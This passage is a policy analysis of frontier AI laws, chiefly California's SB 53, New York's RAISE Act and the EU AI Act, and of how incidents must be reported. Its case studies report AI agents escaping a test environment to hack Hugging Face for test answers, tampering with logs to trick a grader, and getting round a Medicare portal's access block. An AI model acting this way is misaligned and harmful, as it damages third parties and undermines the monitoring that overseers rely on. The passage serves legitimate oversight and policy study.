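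Under a pure disclosure law, the state would have no case against a developer that published what it had to and told the truth. SB 1047's release ban let the Attorney General argue in court that the developer's model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, ask the judge to order it withdrawn, and seek up to $20 million if the threat was imminent. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a complete plan would be evidence for the defence but would not by itself prove reasonable care.

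This power was real, but slow and uncertain. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and the state had to convince a judge, whereas licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If the developer had already published the weights, an injunction could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

### Supporters and opponents

Besides Calvin's organisation, the sponsors were Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) quotes Hinton praising its balance and calling for "legislation with real teeth". Anthropic viewed the bill more favourably after the amendments. *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) reported that the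 company thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous".

Opponents, including the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other prominent California Democrats in Washington, feared that the bill would stifle innovation. Tech Policy Press described the Democrats' opposition as a blow to the bill's prospects. OpenAI, which thought that such rules should come from Congress, also opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision. He agreed that federal legislation would be welcome but did not expect Congress to act soon.

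Opposition in the state Senate grew even as the bill became milder. The Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) and the final text by 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

### The veto, premise by premise

Newsom (2024) began his veto message by asking whether a law should depend on the cost and computing behind a model or on the system's actual risks. Wiener usually defended the $100 million threshold by saying that it spared most start-ups, which addresses fairness to small companies but not danger. A better reply, based on the bill's text, is that size determined only who had to assess a model, while the release ban depended on the risk that the model posed.

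Newsom next argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's dollar test did permanently exclude cheap models, and the only provision that covered them protected employees who reported a dangerous model of any size. Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He had a point, because a law that covered small models would burden many more of the companies whose freedom to innovate Newsom wanted to protect.

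He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was deployed, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The sponsors did not address this objection in their statements on the veto. The setting is the most important factor for harms such as unfair hiring decisions, but it matters much less for weapons, since a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so even when deployed as a homework helper.

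Newsom's last premise was that rules must rest on evidence. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of where their capabilities were heading. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped to write it. Calvin argued that the veto was a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. They disagreed less about the facts than about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts, and Newsom set no standard for that in his veto message.

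Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that it might have to act without Congress, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not criticise the audits, the incident reports or the Attorney General's powers. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the influence of a wealthy industry. Whatever the motive, the reasons Newsom gave did not by themselves require a law limited to disclosure.

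### From the veto to a disclosure law

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three scholars to study how California should regulate frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill.

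The California Report on Frontier AI Policy counted modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

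Even so, they judged the evidence on the gravest risks incomplete, and companies held much of what existed. On a 2024 index of developers' openness, companies scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects in use. The tobacco and oil industries had shown what can happen when companies keep their own research on harm from the public.

After the veto, the argument turned to disclosure. If rules must rest on evidence and companies hold most of it, the first rules should get companies to disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended public reporting of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents, defined narrowly at first. They expected the cost to be low, since companies already produce much of this information for internal use.

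They thought disclosure was not enough and called third-party assessment "essential", because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. They also advised against using training compute as the only threshold, and against using general measures of company size, since small firms can build influential models.

On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that drew on the report and expanded his new bill, SB 53, according to Encode AI (2025). An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. It also lists concessions that legislators had since made to opponents, including dropping independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The report's influence led legislators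 to start with disclosure, and bargaining with opponents left few other requirements in the bill.

The narrower bill, SB 53, met less resistance. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign it at roughly 75%. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the report's three leaders said that the bill moved the state towards their principle of "trust but verify".

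SB 53 still relies on a compute threshold, so Newsom's objection about small, dangerous models also applies to it. A crude threshold is easier to accept when the duties are light, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork. But light duties also mean that, in the test case above, a developer complies with SB 53 if it publishes a complete plan, follows it and describes the risks honestly, and the Attorney General cannot use that law to have the model withdrawn.

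## Transparency reporting: SB 53 and the laws that followed

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write and publish their own safety plans. A developer that breaks its plan risks a fine of up to $1 million. The law's heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

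### The safety plan

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to those tests
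- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outside assessors
- revising the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight

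The law lists the topics a company must address but lets the company decide how to address them, without requiring any specific test, threshold or safeguard. For example, a company could probably cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it used none. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting, but the law standardises only the topics.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

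### Reports on each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller developer's report doesn't have to mention danger, but a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already issue with a model.

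The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A model that the company only trains, tests and uses in-house therefore needs no transparency report. To cover part of this gap, the law requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, and are exempt from the public records law.

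### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General see the full plan on request, so the office has to rely on general investigative powers such as subpoenas.

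The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to judging a company's safety work on its merits. If a developer called its model harmless after a careless test, a court could find the statement unreasonable even if the developer believed it.

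### Whistleblowers

Disclosure rules depend partly on people inside the company, because outsiders can't see whether staff follow a published plan. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a covered employee who reports either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof, and can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company.

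If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to each person who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

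SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. A product engineer who found a falsified safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

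### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 1047's penalties were larger but usually required harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53's do not.

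The penalty section covers only large developers. Smaller developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

Enforcement also takes staff. The state Justice Department expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), and said it could not do the work without extra funding. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final law assigned to the Office of Emergency Services.

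### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents, its whistleblower protection, its enforcement by the Attorney General and its threshold of 10^26 operations. It also kept the proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what legislators dropped from SB 1047. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, take precautions before training or hire yearly auditors. It gives them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and its penalties do not rise with the cost of computing. It also does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk or require computing clusters to check their customers. Unlike SB 1047, however, it requires the regular risk summaries on in-house use.

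### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

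She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. California's text replaced much of the original, though several New York provisions survived, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. Depending on how far its rulemaking power reaches, the office might be able to tell companies in binding detail what to write under the ten headings. No California agency can do this, so the difference could matter a great deal.

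The size of New York's new penalties is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions a cap of $1 million per violation, but the terms Hochul announced in December 2025 allowed up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure to officials and less on disclosure to the public. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training data, training compute and energy use, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluation methods and results. The Act does not require companies to publish a safety plan, but those that sign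 the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety and security write one and send it to the AI Office.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers publish one and must follow it | Large developers publish one and must follow it | Only under the voluntary code, mainly for the AI Office |
| Documents on each model | Public report; risk summaries from large developers only | Public report, largely on California's pattern | Technical file for officials, information for companies that build on the model, public summary of training content |
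| Other information for government | Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Disclosures filed with the state | Further information that the Commission requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation; accounts differ on repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties for new models since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |

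For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million. A fine that size could change a company's plans, but a $1 million fine probably wouldn't if a release were worth far more. EU officials can also use the technical file to ask how a developer reached its conclusions. European citizens can't read the file, so they depend on the AI Office to read it for them.

### A weak plan, faithfully kept

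A hypothetical developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if every member of an internal panel agrees, after one day's review, that it would let an untrained person build a weapon. If they all agree, the company will apply "such safeguards as management considers appropriate". The framework covers all ten topics, and the company follows it exactly. One panel member disagrees, so the company releases the model with an honest account of the process.

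The company has complied with SB 53. The Attorney General could act only by showing that the framework left out a topic or that the company made a misleading statement about the risk.

Suppose one company publishes a weak safety plan, while a rival promises four weeks of outside testing before each release. If the rival, under pressure, cuts one test to three weeks, it has broken its framework and faces a fine, even though it has been more careful than the first company. The law thus gives companies a reason to promise little, and gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Public criticism may push the other way, since anyone can see that the first company's plan is weak, but only if customers, investors or legislators act on what they read.

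### A plan rewritten before a release

A third developer's plan requires outside experts to try to defeat a model's safeguards before release if the model scores above 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In February its new model scores 72%. On 1 March the company raises the threshold to 80%, and on 3 March it releases the model without having outside experts test the safeguards. On 31 March it publishes the new plan and says the old threshold was too cautious.

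On a plain reading of SB 53, the developer has met its deadline and kept to its plan. The law requires the developer to justify the change but sets no standard for doing so, and no official has to approve the change. For four weeks the public could use the model while the company still promised outside testing on its website. In the meantime, the Attorney General could challenge any claim by the company that it had followed the published version.

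If the company had instead changed the threshold on 5 March, it would have been in breach on the day of release. The two cases differ only in the date of an internal decision, which outsiders can't see. The Attorney General therefore needs board minutes, internal messages or a witness to tell whether the company broke its promise or changed it first. A duty to publish changes before they take effect would remove much of this difficulty, but the company could still lower its standard.

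### Measuring and comparing

Such plans depend on developers being able to measure dangerous capabilities. A 60% threshold means little if the test doesn't predict what a determined user could do with the model, or if the developer hasn't tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

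Readers also have to be able to compare plans. Two companies' frameworks might both promise continuous monitoring of models in testing, even if one company uses trained staff and the other uses a second AI model. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or restrain them through prompts.

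*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

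The study dates from just before SB 53 took effect, so it measures what companies wrote voluntarily. It also covers only the written plans, and a company with a thin plan may still have careful engineers. But the scores show that a diligent reader can rank the plans. They also show that the law's ten headings would leave most of the weaknesses in place, since the law requires neither numerical risk limits nor a commitment to pause.

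### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the plan required safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

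*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). The company said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had issued with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

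OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A court would therefore have to interpret the promise and then decide a factual question that OpenAI can't answer with certainty.

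SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI told the public about its compliance. The exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, however, OpenAI would not have breached the framework. The law has no rule that an ambiguous promise counts against the company that wrote it. Such a rule would give developers a reason to write clearly.

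The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The models were still in testing, so OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on them, and the law's list of reportable incidents is narrow.

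The framework duty may still have applied. OpenAI's plan has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow the plan during testing, that could be a violation, depending on what OpenAI committed to in it, even though the attack itself was not reportable.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but some of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies.

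The older laws may have been attractive because of their remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

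The case also tests how well an attorney general can check a developer's claims. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. According to the state, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. The California Department of Justice also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on the dispute, but if the state's account is right, even a subpoena in a prominent case did not quickly get the information needed to check a company's promises.

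### Is disclosure enough for now?

A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, defended the bill as a modest way to fill a gap. In a passage quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the coalition argued that companies were managing grave risks with no duty to tell the public how, and that the bill would require little of them beyond what they already did voluntarily. The bill would prescribe no technical standards, which was sensible because a test or safeguard written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2027. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence for better rules, as the governor's working group had hoped.

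Critics answer that the law lets each company set its own standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued that the state can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". CBS News quoted her in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, a report on two laws about AI auditors that Newsom signed in 2026.

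Transparency laws do little about a developer that promises almost nothing, but defenders can fairly point to two benefits. A self-written promise is better with a fine attached than without one. Before SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking its word. Legislators can also learn from what companies publish which safeguards are practical, since a company that already uses one can hardly call it impossible.

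The law has so far been a weak source of evidence. The incidents that most changed the debate in 2026 became public without it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their models' escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so it is too early to know what officials have learned in confidence.

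One response is to widen disclosure. In August OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor these models for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would go beyond publication by requiring every covered developer to take particular precautions, whatever its own plan contained. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers.

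Newsom has moved further beyond disclosure. In September he asked state agencies how California could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If the legislature adopted the baseline safety standards that the state recommended in November, the developer with the one-day panel could no longer comply just by following its own plan.

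## Incident reporting: what counts, who notices and how fast

Incident reporting is a small burden, since a report can be a few sentences long. Yet when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company and a foreign government in the summer of 2026, no US law in force clearly required OpenAI to report either event.

### Four definitions

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

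- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

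The injury condition removes most of the value of the first item. If thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them in an attack in November, the developer has nothing to report under this item until the attack hurts someone. Even then, the developer has to know that the attackers used the stolen copy.

The condition also weakens SB 53's fastest deadline. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the deception clause allows a warning before anyone is hurt. A theft or loss of control doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so the 24-hour deadline can apply to these events only if more people are at risk.

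According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in the same way. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury condition from both clauses, so a developer would have to report a theft of weights even if it had harmed nobody. The bill keeps the other two kinds of incident.

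The federal wording may be too broad in places. Unauthorised access to weights could include an employee opening a file without permission. The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined. The term could cover only cases where a developer can't stop a model, or every case where an agent goes beyond what it was allowed to do, which could happen often at a company running thousands of agents.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, even if the model did what its user wanted. If a user killed one person with a model's help, the developer might have to report it in the EU but probably not in California, where misuse counts only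 on a catastrophic scale.

| | SB 53 (and RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Only if death or injury results | Always | Under the code, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Always, but undefined | If it leads to a listed harm |
| Deceiving the developer | If it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | If it leads to a listed harm |
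| Recipient | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

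### The Hugging Face attack, clause by clause

The July attack grew out of a test of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of SB 53's clauses clearly don't apply. The attack injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out, but it covers only incidents that meet all of its conditions.

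One condition is that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had tried to trick the program that scored the test, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI's technical report also describes such attempts, but says that they didn't affect the logs its monitors see and that there was little evidence of agents trying to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents deceived a grading program, which measures a model but doesn't control it. The counterargument is that a developer also monitors its models through logs, and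 that the condition doesn't require the deception to succeed.

The incident must also fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking and not deception.

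The last condition is a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, since the attack did little damage and was far from causing mass injury. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could do harm on the required scale. OpenAI also says in its own report that the capabilities on display represent "a critical shift in the security landscape", which a prosecutor could use to argue that the condition was met.

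California has taken the opposite view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. The same questions would arise under the RAISE Act once it is in force.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, because its agents had left their test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI might reply that it shut off the agents' access within hours of finding it, so control was never really lost. Arnold and Llerena think "loss of control" is hard to define and arguably doesn't fit this case. They would prefer a duty to report events that reveal unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities or a failure of safety measures.

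It is also uncertain whether the European rules cover this incident. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and an internal research model carried out most of the attack.

OpenAI published an account on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Those authorities may or may not have included the EU's AI Office. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If OpenAI also voluntarily sent California a report, the public might never know, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

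### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got round the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been exposed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

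The answer under SB 53 is clearer here than in the Hugging Face case. Nobody died or was injured, and the controls the agent evaded belonged to the Australian government. The deception clause applies only when a model deceives its own developer, and there is no public evidence that this agent did. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the intrusion to California.

Whether the incident counts under the FRONTIER Act depends on what "loss of control" means. If it broadly covers unintended actions, the incident fits, because OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". If it only covers cases where the developer can't stop the model, the difficulty is that OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time but didn't know it was doing anything that needed stopping.

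Even if the federal bill had clearly required a report, the report would have gone to the US government, not Australia's. None of the US reporting provisions requires a developer to tell the victim. California's law, whose reporting section Counsel Stack reproduces, lets officials pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments or companies under attack. Australia is considering its own standards, which may require AI firms to report accidental hacks.

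### When the clock starts

| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | 7 to 13 July (the period OpenAI let investigators treat as the incident) | 18 June |
| Victim knew | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, by email to a public mailbox |

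Every deadline in these laws starts at some point when the developer knows of the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found the connection on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, the European code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI's public statement came before all of these deadlines, although a blog post is not a report to the right office. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the connection, as agents were already storing material from the attack by 9 July, 11 days earlier.

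In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the intrusion and the email. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 September at the latest. Under California's 15-day rule, the email on 10 September would have been in time if OpenAI discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

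How soon a company must report also depends on when the reporting period begins. Under SB 53, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could gain time by being slow to decide what it has found. The FRONTIER Act's period begins once the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company with those facts couldn't gain time by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished.

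To enforce a 72-hour rule, a regulator would still have to find out when the company had the facts. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether those signs would have been enough to start the 72-hour period. The outside investigators might have settled this, but they had agreed not to examine when the company learned what it knew or whether it responded properly.

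Missing the deadline would cost more under the federal bill. Both measures have a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. A report seven days late could cost up to $7 million.

### Noticing

Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its models' past activity.

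Transluce, an outside non-profit research laboratory, found other incidents that had not been disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. In late May OpenAI agents probed Data USA, a site that displays federal statistics, and tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Neither attempt seems to have succeeded.

To find such events, a developer has to record what its agents do, keep the records and search them for behaviour that nobody predicted. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a large developer's safety plan to cover how it identifies incidents, but their reporting sections don't set a minimum for logging. A company with poor logs will therefore find fewer incidents to report than a careful rival, and a regulator that counted reports could easily mistake it for the safer company.

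METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. It had documented dozens of cases across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely.

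### Who reads the report

OpenAI's email about Medicare went to an address that researchers use to report possible vulnerabilities. Engadget reports that officials checked it once a day and saw the message on 11 September. The agency that runs the portal told Australia's cybersecurity centre on 15 September, and the responsible minister heard on 17 September. The government lost another week because the warning had not gone to someone who could recognise its importance. Albanese called both the delay and OpenAI's method of notification unacceptable.

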